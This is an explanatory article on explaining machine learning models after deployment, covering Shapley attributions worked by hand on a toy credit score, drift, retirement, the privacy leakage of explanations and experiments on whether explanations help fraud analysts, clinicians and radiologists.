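# Explaining machine learning systems during deployment, monitoring and retirement

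## What is being explained, and what are deployment, monitoring and retirement?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the set of methods for explaining why a machine learning model gave an output. A machine learning model is a function with numbers, called parameters, that are set using data. A developer runs a training procedure that adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit many past cases. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to identify patients at risk. A person can follow a model with three parameters by hand but not one with a billion, and much of the demand for XAI comes from models too large to follow.

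Researchers designed most XAI methods for a fixed model and a fixed dataset, but a system in use has neither. New people apply, the developer retrains the model, and staff who had no part in building it act on its outputs. Eventually the organisation switches it off, perhaps while some of its decisions are still in dispute. The vocabulary is also unsettled. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers on the field's open problems and found no agreement on what an explanation is. They also found papers using the same term for different concepts and different terms for the same concept.

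### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is an account of why a model gave an output, made for a person or another program. "The model refused this loan mostly because of two missed payments" is an explanation. Saeed and Omlin define explainability as providing insights to a targeted audience to fulfil a need. A single refusal can call for several explanations, because the applicant wants to know what to change and the data scientist wants to know whether the model has picked up an error in the data.

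In September 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published TS 6254, a technical specification titled *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. Its public draft distinguishes between a rationale, which names causes that affected a decision, and a justification, which gives information sufficient to choose that decision without assuming that the information played any part in it. For example, a lender's letter might cite two missed payments as the reason for a refusal. If the lender's policy allows refusal on that ground but the model had no access to payment records, the letter gives a justification for the decision but a false account of how the model reached it.

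Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. The lender's letter has none, because it names a feature the model never used. The draft includes a similar measure, "behavioural accuracy", which compares the outcomes an explanation leads to with the decisions the system makes. A rule such as "two missed payments mean refusal" scores badly on this measure if the system accepts a third of the people with two missed payments. The draft also distinguishes local explanations, which cover a single prediction, from global ones, which describe how the model makes predictions in general.

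An explanation can also be about either a model or the system that contains it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, points out in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) that people often treat "AI system" and "AI model" as synonyms, though they are not. A model needs other software to do anything, and one system can contain several models. The EDPS gives the example of a voice translator in which one model transcribes speech, a second translates the text and a third turns the translation back into speech. At a lender, the model produces a score, while the approval threshold, the code that fetches the payment record and the letter to the applicant are other parts of the system. An explanation of the score can therefore have perfect fidelity and still miss the reason for a refusal, for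 instance that the system fetched somebody else's record.

### One credit score, worked by hand

Take an invented lender with a very simple model:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments

Income is measured in tens of thousands. The lender approves anyone who scores 5 or more. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and two missed payments has the input (4, 2) and scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the lender refuses the application.

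A feature attribution explains one output by giving each input feature a number for its contribution. For this applicant, it might be "income −2, missed payments −4.5". *The Explanation Game* (2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which the attributions add up to the difference between the output and a reference value, or baseline. The baseline is typically the model's average output, but it can also be the output for a neutral input, such as an empty string for a text classifier. The background data is the sample of cases used to compute the baseline. In the lender's background data, the mean income is 5 and the mean number of missed payments is 0.5.

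The most common way to divide up the difference comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing a payoff among players who had earned it together. SHAP is a family of feature attribution methods that treats the features as the players. The Shapley value of feature *j* is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

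In this formula, *N* is the set of all *M* features, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *j*. *v*(*S*) is the expected output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the others vary as in the background data. The bracket is the change in expected output when *j* joins the group. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. The formula therefore gives the average change in expected output when *j* is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the applicant's features one at a time.

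With two features there are only four groups to work out:

| Features revealed | Expected score |
|---|---|
| none | 2 × 5 − 3 × 0.5 = 8.5 |
| income | 2 × 4 − 3 × 0.5 = 6.5 |
| missed payments | 2 × 5 − 3 × 2 = 4 |
| both | 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 2 |

Revealing income first moves the score from 8.5 to 6.5, and revealing it second moves the score from 4 to 2. Both changes are −2, so the Shapley value of income is −2. Revealing missed payments changes the score by −4.5 in either order. The two contributions sum to −6.5, the change from the baseline of 8.5 to the score of 2.

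The order made no difference because the model is linear. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) contains the general proof: if the model is linear and the features are independent, the change that *j* brings is the same for every group *S*, and since the fractions sum to one the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_j=\beta_j\,(x_j^*-E[x_j])$$

or weight times (value minus background mean). For income that is 2 × (4 − 5) = −2, and for missed payments −3 × (2 − 0.5) = −4.5. The minus sign on income is easy to misread. More income always raises this score, and the applicant's 40,000 puts 8 points into it. The contribution is negative only because the average person in the background data earns more.

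Shapley values are popular largely because of a uniqueness result. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four properties that no other attribution method has in combination. Efficiency means that the attributions sum to the output minus the baseline. Symmetry means that features that make equal differences get equal attributions, and uninformativeness means that a feature that makes no difference gets zero. Additivity means that the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sums of the attributions for each model.

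These properties leave open how the unrevealed features should vary. A program can draw them from the whole background data regardless of the revealed values, which gives the interventional version, or only from cases that share the revealed values, which gives the observational (or conditional) version. The two versions agree when the features are independent but differ when they are correlated, in which case the simple linear form holds in general only for the interventional version.

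Suppose the lender also records reminder letters, one for every missed payment, and the model gives them a weight of zero. The interventional version assigns 0 to the letters and −4.5 to missed payments. In the observational version, the number of letters gives the same information as the number of missed payments, so each gets −2.25. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a similar linear model, in which a feature with zero weight gets as much credit as the correlated feature that the model uses, and notes that this contradicts a common intuition. The interventional numbers seem better for explaining what the model computes, while the observational ones are more informative about which facts go together with a low score.

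Linear models also make the method look more informative than it is for some other models. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and each has a mean of zero. Every feature then receives the same share of the output, whatever its own value. With inputs of 1 and 6, for example, the product is 6 and each feature gets 3. The arithmetic is correct, but the reader learns almost nothing from it. Shapley values are also hard to compute, because the number of feature groups doubles with each added feature and passes a million at 20 features. Saeed and Omlin list this computational burden among the weaknesses of existing methods, and software often estimates the values from a sample of groups.

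A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. For the refused applicant, it could be "With one missed payment instead of two, you would have scored 5 and received the loan." An income of 55,000 would also have been enough, and which change is smaller depends on how the designer weighs a missed payment against 15,000 of income. The choice matters to the applicant, who may be able to earn more but cannot now pay last year's bill on time. Recourse is a change that a person can make to obtain a different decision, so a counterfactual explanation provides recourse only if the change is within that person's power.

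The counterfactual depended on the threshold of 5, which did not affect the attribution. It did not depend on the background means. A change to one part of the system can therefore alter one kind of explanation without affecting the other.

### When the data or the model moves

Stability is how similar explanations remain across time, data samples or model versions. If the lender refreshes its background data and the mean income falls from 5 to 4, the same applicant's income contribution goes from −2 to 0, although the model, the applicant and the score of 2 are unchanged. Stability therefore differs from fidelity, because both attributions describe the model correctly, each against its own baseline, but a person who received both letters would reasonably suspect a mistake.

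The population behind the background data can shift in two ways. Data drift, also called covariate shift, is a change in the distribution of the inputs, written P(X). For example, the lender opens branches in a poorer region and the average applicant's income falls from 50,000 to 40,000. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the true outcome, written P(Y|X), where Y is whether the borrower repays. For example, interest rates rise and people with the same income and payment record default more often than they used to. The formula still gives the applicant a 2, but a 2 now means a higher risk of default.

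Both kinds of drift can occur together, and both give a developer reason to retrain. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of course material on a European Union website, describes two ways to retrain. Incremental retraining updates the existing model with new data. It is quick, but the model can lose what it learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting). Full retraining builds the model again from the start, which takes more computing. According to the chapter, many organisations combine the two, with a full retrain every month or year and small, urgent updates in between. Both methods can change the model's weights, which can change the contributions and the counterfactuals.

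### From inception to retirement

The ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines a life cycle as the evolution of a system "from conception through retirement" and divides it into eight stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement.

The lender's first four stages would go roughly like this. At inception, it defines the problem of predicting repayment and chooses a type of model. During design and development, it prepares the data and trains the model. During verification and validation, it tests the score on cases not used in training. Deployment, in the standard's narrow sense, means putting the system in place so that branches can use it. Many authors use the word more broadly for the whole period of use, and a "deployed model" usually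 means one already in use.

Full use of the system begins with the operation and monitoring stage. Monitoring means measuring a system repeatedly after people have begun to use it, for example by checking the average score and the refusal rate every week. Staff may not use the system as planned, and *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, from a companion course on data protection law, notes that an AI system's purpose in use may differ from the one its designers intended. The model may also change during this stage through "continuous learning", which ISO/IEC define as incremental training while the system operates. In continuous validation, the lender keeps checking whether the score still predicts repayment and retrains the model if it does not. Re-evaluation is a broader review of whether the system still serves its purpose, complies with the law and meets current expectations of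 fairness, and it can lead the lender to return to the inception stage and redesign the system.

Other bodies divide the lifecycle differently. The EDPS has nine stages because it treats data acquisition and preparation as a separate one. The Australian Government's *AI system lifecycle* has three: discover, operate and retire. All of these lifecycles end with retirement.

Retirement is the end of a system's use, whether planned or forced. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* lists the common reasons: the system is obsolete, a better model has replaced it, or business needs or regulations have changed. The chapter recommends planning for retirement as early as inception. Staff then trace everything that feeds the system and everything that relies on its output, because a forgotten connection can continue to have effects. For example, a fraud detector that a bank believed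 it had switched off can keep sending alarms to customers. Staff also record why the system is being retired, what it was used for and the dates it was in use.

Retiring a system differs from retiring a model. The Australian Government's guidance *Decommission* covers the entire production system and treats retiring a single model or dataset as a separate activity, which can happen while the system keeps running. A lender that retrains its model every month retires twelve models a year while the system stays in service. This difference may matter little by December to an applicant whom the March model refused, because the function that scored her is out of service either way. The ISO/IEC (2023) standard on the data life cycle places "data decommissioning" one stage before "system decommissioning". If the lender deleted its background data during data decommissioning, it could still compute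 the score of 2 but could no longer reproduce the −2 and the −4.5, unless somebody had kept the averages of that data.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 applies this life cycle to explainability. Clause 7 of the public draft has a heading for each of the eight stages. For development, verification and deployment, it separately covers what to do about the component that produces explanations and what explanations contribute to the work of that stage. It does not divide the later stages this way. The draft's contents list puts the headings for operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation and retirement all on page 14, along with the start of the next clause, so these four stages share at most a page, while the earlier stages take about five. The published text may divide the space differently.

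Saeed and Omlin, who sort the field's research directions by phase, use a coarser scheme of design, development and deployment. They say the deployment phase lasts "until we stop using the solutions (or maybe after that)". There are good reasons to include the period after use ends. The Australian Government's *Statement 41*, on shutting down an AI system, requires agencies to keep the system's records, including those from the retirement itself, for later audits and inquiries. An applicant whom the lender refused in the system's last week might also ask for the reasons only after the system has been retired.

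## Why does explaining a model become harder once it is in use?

During development, most of the people who want explanations of a model are the ones building it. They can wait an hour for a result. They know the true outcome of every test case, they work on one version of the model at a time, and nobody outside the team sees the explanation. All five conditions can fail once the model is in use.

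### A wider audience

An attribution such as "income −2, missed payments −4.5" suits the data scientist who built the lender's model, because she knows the numbers are relative to an average applicant. A loan officer reading the same line has to decide whether to overrule the score, and an auditor has to decide whether the refusal met a legal standard, which the line does not mention.

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) believed their paper, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, was the first study of how organisations use explanations in practice. They interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools and described what they needed. The other thirty or so described what their organisations had deployed. Most of those organisations were members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops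 good practice for the field, so the average company at the time probably used explanations less.

Machine learning engineers were the most common readers of explanations and mostly used them to check a model before deployment. Of the eight uses the paper tabulates, engineers received the explanations in five, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators in one each. The person the decision was about did not receive the explanation in any of the eight. Feature attribution was the most popular technique, and Shapley values were the most popular form of it.

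One company in the study computed Shapley values for banks' credit models. Risk analysts reviewed them before launch, loan staff had access to them, and customer support could use them to tell people what had gone into a decision. The paper's example is "55% of the decision was decided by your age". The company hoped to show applicants these explanations directly but had not yet done so. A bank might understandably hesitate, since the sentence could prompt a complaint about age discrimination and offers no recourse.

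The organisations also tended to treat the judgement of domain experts as the standard for a good explanation. The computed explanations often differed from that judgement, partly because models pick up correlations that have no causal basis. A bank would rather not include such a correlation in a letter to a customer, even though an engineer looking for faults wants to see it.

Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, asked similar questions in manufacturing and related industries. They held 36 interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with people at Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes, and compared the answers with the research literature for each stage of the life cycle. All the authors worked at Siemens, so their findings lean towards one company's concerns. They too found that most methods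 served data scientists who were evaluating a model, and that practitioners rarely used many of the methods researchers had proposed for other stages.

The interviewees disagreed about who would look after a running system. Some named service technicians, automation engineers and operators, while others thought only data scientists could do the job. They also disagreed about whether to monitor the model, the data or a business measure such as factory throughput. These disagreements make explanations hard to design, because a technician and a data scientist need different ones. Decker and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from raw sensor readings over time but whose explanations use frequencies, which may be how their reader thinks about the machine.

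Both studies are now old, and practice has become more organised since. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies published up to August 2025. In the studies from before 2022, practitioners improvised explanations with little guidance. Many of those from 2023 onwards describe formal requirements, internal audits and staff in healthcare and finance whose job includes designing explanations with domain experts. The review is weaker evidence on whether affected people now receive better explanations, because it mostly collects what practitioners say about their own work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) still disagreed about what an explanation is and found it hard to judge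 whether one was good.

Once a model is in use, auditors may also ask whether its explanations meet a regulatory standard. *TRACE* (2026) describes a fraud detection model that processed 50,000 transactions a day with an accuracy of 98.46%. The team had SHAP in place, and its monitoring showed nothing wrong. Then regulatory auditors asked whether the explanation for a specific decision met the standard in banking regulation, and for a significant proportion of decisions it did not. This is the paper's own account, used to motivate the framework it proposes, so it is more an illustration than a finding. Software can still produce an attribution for every decision when nobody has established that those attributions are adequate for a regulator. Explanation methods can also be manipulated, so an auditor cannot rely on an explanation alone.

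### Speed and volume

An engineer can compute explanations for a few hundred test cases overnight, but a lender that wants to give reasons with every refusal may have to compute them while the customer waits. For this reason, *Rule of Thumb* (2026) treats explanation in the laboratory and explanation in production as separate problems, the second of which requires methods that scale. Many of the people Decker and colleagues interviewed said that the amount of computation explanations require hindered deployment.

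The computation needed for Shapley values grows with the number of feature groups, which doubles with each added feature, so *n* features give 2ⁿ groups. The interventional version averages the model's output over the background data to get the expected output for each group, so it runs the model once per background case for every group.

| Features | Groups | Model runs with 100 background cases |
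|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 400 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 105 million |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 107 billion |

If one run takes a thousandth of a second, an exact explanation of a single decision with 20 features takes about 29 hours. The lender's linear score avoids this because linear models have a short formula, but few other models do. Decker and colleagues cite a proof that exact Shapley values are intractable even for logistic regression, which is only a linear score passed through an S-shaped curve to give a probability.

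Sampling avoids most of the computation. The program draws a random order of the features and a random background case, replaces that case's values, one feature at a time, with the applicant's, and records how the output changes at each step. With 20 features this takes 21 model runs, so a thousand random orders take 21,000 runs, or 21 seconds at the same speed. The average change for each feature estimates its Shapley value, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Because the sampling is random, an applicant who asks twice can get slightly different numbers for the same decision unless the lender stores the first answer or the random seed.

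TreeSHAP saves work in a different way, by using the structure of decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of questions about the input, and any one path through it tests only a few features. All the groups that differ only in features the path never tests give the same result on that path, so the algorithm can handle them together. Direct calculation for a set of trees grows with

$$T \times L \times 2^n$$

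where *T* is the number of trees and *L* the largest number of end points in a tree. TreeSHAP grows with

$$T \times L \times D^2$$

where *D* is the greatest depth. For 100 trees with 32 end points each, a depth of 5 and 20 features, the first expression is about 3.4 billion and the second is 80,000. These are rates of growth and not timings, but they explain why exact attributions are practical for tree models, which are common in credit scoring. The method does not work for neural networks.

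For neural networks, gradient-based methods are fairly quick. A gradient measures how much the output changes for a tiny change in each input, and a program can usually compute it in one backward pass through the network. Another option is to train a second model to predict the attributions directly. Decker and colleagues note that this makes explanations fast once training is done. But the second model can make its own errors, and it needs retraining whenever the main model changes.

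In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested privacy attacks using explanations from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of one input. Each explanation took a few seconds. They estimated that experiments with 10,000 or more explanations would take weeks to months, so they limited each attack to 2,000 cases.

The fraud model in *TRACE* handled 50,000 transactions a day, or one every 1.7 seconds on average. At three seconds per explanation, one machine would need almost 42 hours to explain a day's transactions, but two machines running around the clock could keep up. The delay is harder to remove, because customers at a till cannot wait three extra seconds on every purchase. Newer hardware would shorten the delay, and a larger model would lengthen it.

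An insurer interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues wanted to tell customers which past drivers had most influenced their premium. It used influence functions, which estimate how much each training record affected an output. The calculation involves a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with a million parameters has a matrix with a trillion entries. The method was too slow to use with customers. When the insurer let the calculation finish, many of the influential records turned out to be unusual drivers who affected everyone's premium but were not similar to any particular customer, so faster computers would not have solved the problem.

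An organisation can also compute explanations only when somebody asks for one. This takes much less computation, but the organisation has to keep the model and data behind each decision.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

During development, a lender has a test set of old loans and knows which borrowers repaid. It can separate the model's mistakes from its correct predictions and look at the explanations for each. If the model is usually wrong when a particular feature dominates the explanation, the lender has found a fault.

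Once a lending model is in use, the outcome of a 12-month loan takes up to a year to arrive. A lender that retrains its model every month will have done so eleven or twelve times before it can tell whether the March model's refusals and approvals were sensible. In the meantime, an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model that no longer predicts anything useful. The lender can accurately explain that missed payments lowered an applicant's score without yet knowing whether missed payments are still associated with default.

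The lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, because they have no loan to repay. This also skews its evidence about how applicants repay. Under the lender's formula, an applicant with two missed payments reaches the threshold of 5 only with an income of at least 55,000, so the lender sees how people with two missed payments repay only if they are fairly well paid. It cannot check from its own records whether the −4.5 for missed payments is fair to an applicant earning 40,000. The lender could gather that evidence by making a few loans to people below the threshold, though some of them would probably default.

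Hospitals have a related problem. If a model flags a patient as likely to deteriorate and the staff treat her in time, she does not deteriorate. The prediction then looks like a false alarm in the record, and an explanation that correctly identified the warning signs looks wrong.

Financial regulators expect firms to compare predictions with outcomes. Bhatt and colleagues describe the United States guidance known as SR 11-7 as having three parts: a check that the model is conceptually sound, ongoing monitoring, and an analysis of outcomes. Explanations help most with the conceptual check, which a reviewer can do without knowing which borrowers repaid. But the reviewer usually has to compare the explanations with an expert's intuition, and an expert who learned the business before interest rates rose may make the same mistake as the model.

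When outcomes are missing, organisations can still monitor a model's inputs and outputs. Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, surveyed practitioners between January and April 2022 and analysed 188 complete responses from 25 countries. About 63% of those who answered the question said that their projects monitored inputs and outputs, and 62% said outputs and decisions. Only 28% said "interpretability output", and 13% said fairness. 54% of respondents said that fewer than 40% of their deployed projects were monitored at all.

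These numbers describe respondents, not models. The respondents were recruited through partner companies and social media, and more came from Brazil than from any other country. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 27.8% to 28.3% for the interpretability figure, which cannot be right for 153 answers. The usual formula gives roughly 21% to 35%. Even at 35%, most respondents worked on projects where nobody tracked explanations over time.

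Later work suggests monitoring is still difficult. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of academic and practitioner sources, lists understanding opaque model behaviour and coping with growing scale among the recurring challenges. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners, leaves the monitoring of responsible machine learning to future study.

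### Several versions at once

A developer explaining a model's output usually has the model open already, but a customer service agent at a lender first has to find out which model made the decision. The lender may have been running two versions side by side while testing a replacement, and a system with several models has more possible combinations of versions. The attribution also depends on the background data, the explanation software and its settings, each of which can change independently. If the agent runs today's software on a decision from March, the software will return plausible numbers for a model that did not make the decision. Retraining and drift can also change the explanation for the same person.

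The remedy is to record the version of everything alongside each decision, but organisations find this hard to keep up. In several studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners struggled to maintain documentation while models changed quickly, and some did not know who was responsible for it. In the survey by Zimelewicz and colleagues, 71% of respondents said their organisation did not follow MLOps, a set of practices for automating how models are retrained, released and tracked. Without such automation, people may have to rely on somebody's notes to work out which model made a decision.

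Keeping more records also raises a legal question, because the records include personal data. To recompute an explanation, the lender needs the applicant's income and payment history as they stood on the day of the decision. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* lists collecting, retaining and transferring such evidence lawfully among the challenges of monitoring.

### What explanations give away

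Once explanations go beyond the development team to customers, some customers can use them to learn things about the model or its training data that the organisation meant to keep private. Three of the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed raised this concern.

Two letters can be enough to reveal part of the lender's model and the average income in its background data. Suppose one applicant with an income of 40,000 learns that income contributed −2, and another with 60,000 learns that it contributed +2. The contribution rose by 4 while income rose by two units of 10,000, so the weight on income is 2 per unit. The applicants can then work out that the average income is 50,000.

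Milli, Schmidt and colleagues studied the same problem for gradients in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018). The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, which for the lender would be (2, −3), so a single gradient reveals the whole model. For a simple neural network with one hidden layer, they proved that the number of gradients needed to reconstruct the model depends on the number of hidden units and not on the number of inputs. Such a network behaves like a linear model within certain regions, and the change in gradient from one region to the next reveals the weights of individual units.

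They then trained copies of larger networks, using either the originals' predictions alone or their predictions and gradients. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. For a similar network that classifies small photographs, the copy needed 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. The advantage shrank to about tenfold for two more complex networks. A company might object to copying because a competitor could get its model cheaply, or because people who know the model can game it.

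The experiments assume a service that returns gradients on request, which reveals more than a letter giving three reasons for a refusal. They are most relevant to companies that sell predictions and explanations through a programming interface. Any query limit on such an interface would have to be very strict, since ten queries can be enough.

Shokri and colleagues asked whether explanations allow membership inference, which means working out who was in the training data. This can be harmful even if no record leaks, because anyone in a hospital's training data must have been a patient there. A classifier's decision boundary is where its output switches from one class to another, and training tends to push this boundary away from the training cases. Close to the boundary, a small change to the input has a large effect, so gradients are large and vary a lot between features. Small, even gradients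 therefore suggest that a case was in the training data.

They tested this on six datasets, with equal numbers of training cases and new cases, so that guessing would be right half the time.

| Data | Accuracy on training cases | Accuracy on new cases | Did gradients reveal membership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping histories | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 97% | 29% | No |
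| Photographs, 10 classes | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients' readmission | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census incomes | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack succeeded on data with hundreds or thousands of features, where the model had overfitted (done much better on its training cases than on new ones). It did not succeed on the photograph models, even though they overfitted badly, because their gradients varied so much between images that membership did not stand out. On the census and readmission data, where the models hardly overfitted, the attack was no better than guessing. A credit model with a few dozen features and little overfitting is more like the census and readmission models, so the risk to a lender's customers from this particular attack seems small.

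When Shokri and colleagues combined explanations with other information about the model's outputs, the attack did no better than with the strongest single source. Explanations add most to the risk when a system otherwise releases only its decision. This is common. Lenders, for example, often tell applicants the decision and the reasons but not the score.

Explanations that quote training records are much riskier. Shokri and colleagues also examined influence functions, the method the insurer had tried, and could reconstruct almost the entire training set when the data had many features. People from minorities were at particular risk, because unusual records influence the model more and so appear in explanations more often. General explanations are not automatically safer than individual ones. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, reports that a simple model published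 to explain a complex one can reveal more about whose records were in the training data than the complex model does.

Existing defences each cover part of the problem. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. In experiments by Shokri and colleagues, this made membership inference no more accurate than guessing, but they warn that the noisy inputs can be unlike any real case, which may make the explanation less faithful to the model. When Milli and colleagues tested SmoothGrad as a defence against model copying, it made practically no difference.

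Differential privacy, a more general approach, adds measured noise during training or to the outputs, so that including or leaving out any one person changes the results only slightly. Bhatt and colleagues point to a way to train a differentially private model that also supplies its own explanations. The guarantee only concerns individuals, however, so a model can protect everyone in its training data and still be easy to copy. Milli and colleagues considered it unclear whether differential privacy would stop someone from copying a model using its explanations. Reducing overfitting also helps against membership inference, and developers have other reasons to do it.

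An organisation can also give auditors the full attributions under a duty of confidentiality and give customers only the main reasons. This limits the leak, but customers then have less information if they want to challenge the decision.

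## Do explanations help the people who work with a deployed system?

A loan officer who sees a low score and its attribution can accept the score or overrule it. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A useful explanation reduces at least one of these without making the other much worse. Few experiments have everything needed to test for that: people who do the real job, cases with known outcomes, and a comparison group that gets the model's advice without an explanation.

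### Three fraud analysts, tested twice

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues worked with an online retailer whose model scores payments for fraud. Three professional analysts reviewed 1,300 past transactions on which the model had been uncertain, half of them fraudulent. They began with the transaction details alone, then also saw the model's score, and finally also saw the six features that most influenced it. The features came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (an attribution method for tree-based models).

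| Information shown | Transactions | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 s |
| Score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 s |
| Score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 s |

With the score alone, the analysts were faster but barely more accurate than chance. Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but none of the differences from the score alone was statistically significant.

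Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same retailer and analysts, using 500 transactions in each condition. They kept the real fraud rate of 15% and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. They also added two placebo explanations to test whether any benefit came from the content of the real ones. One placebo listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an IP address.

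Accuracy is a poor measure at this fraud rate. An analyst who approved everything would be right about 85% of the time, which is more than the real analysts managed in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. With their estimates filled in, it is

$$\text{regret}=\frac{0.8\,V_{\text{declined}}+3\,V_{\text{missed}}}{4\,V_{\text{honest}}}$$

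where *V* is a total dollar value: of honest orders the analysts declined, of fraud they let through, and of all honest orders. Declining an honest $100 order costs $80, because the customer may not try again or come back. Missing a $100 fraud costs $300. An honest order counts four times because customers return.

| Information shown | Regret | Average time | Passed to senior analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
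| Details only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 2.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 1.6% |

The score saved 28 seconds per case. Each case referred upwards counts as ten extra minutes, so about 22 of those seconds came from fewer referrals rather than quicker reading. Adding explanations made this saving smaller and did not significantly reduce regret. Placebo explanations did about as well as the real methods.

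The analysts said they were sure of their decision in 36% of cases with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone, even though regret was highest with LIME. The difference in regret may be due to chance, but a company that judged the options only by its analysts' confidence would have chosen LIME.

A failure to find a benefit with only three people does not prove there is none. They also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with the placebos last, and may have learned to ignore explanations by then. Another reason for caution is that the score lowered accuracy in the first experiment but raised it in the second. This may have happened because analysts used to seeing little fraud misjudged a sample that was half fraudulent.

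### Heatmaps for clinicians and factory workers

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. They had 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 226 of them saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Each explanation was a heatmap over the chest X-ray, marking the regions the prediction was based on.

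Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, their university's account of the study, that clinicians working alone were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. Models deliberately trained to be biased, for example to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps did not restore it, even when they highlighted an irrelevant feature such as low bone density. To catch the error, a clinician had to work out what the heatmap was highlighting and then realise that it had no bearing on the diagnosis.

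The participants were not treating patients. A doctor at the bedside has more information to help her catch a bad prediction, but less time to do it.

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from two experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one, every worker on one shift at a Siemens factory looked for defects in 200 pictures of electronic products. In the other, 113 US radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays. Everyone saw the model's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw heatmaps. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of image, for instance defective and faultless products.

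| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory, heatmaps reduced both kinds of mistake and took no extra time. Among the radiologists, heatmaps reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance. The radiologists' accuracy still rose because most of the model's predictions were correct.

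This matters for a model in use, because its accuracy can fall. If *p* is the share of predictions that are correct, the heatmaps changed the radiologists' share of correct decisions by roughly

$$9.7\,p-6.9\,(1-p)$$

percentage points. That is a gain of 6.4 points when the model is right 80% of the time, 3.1 points at 60%, and a loss below about 42%. The calculation assumes that radiologists go on treating the heatmaps in the same way as the model gets worse, and it counts a missed lesion and a false alarm as equally bad.

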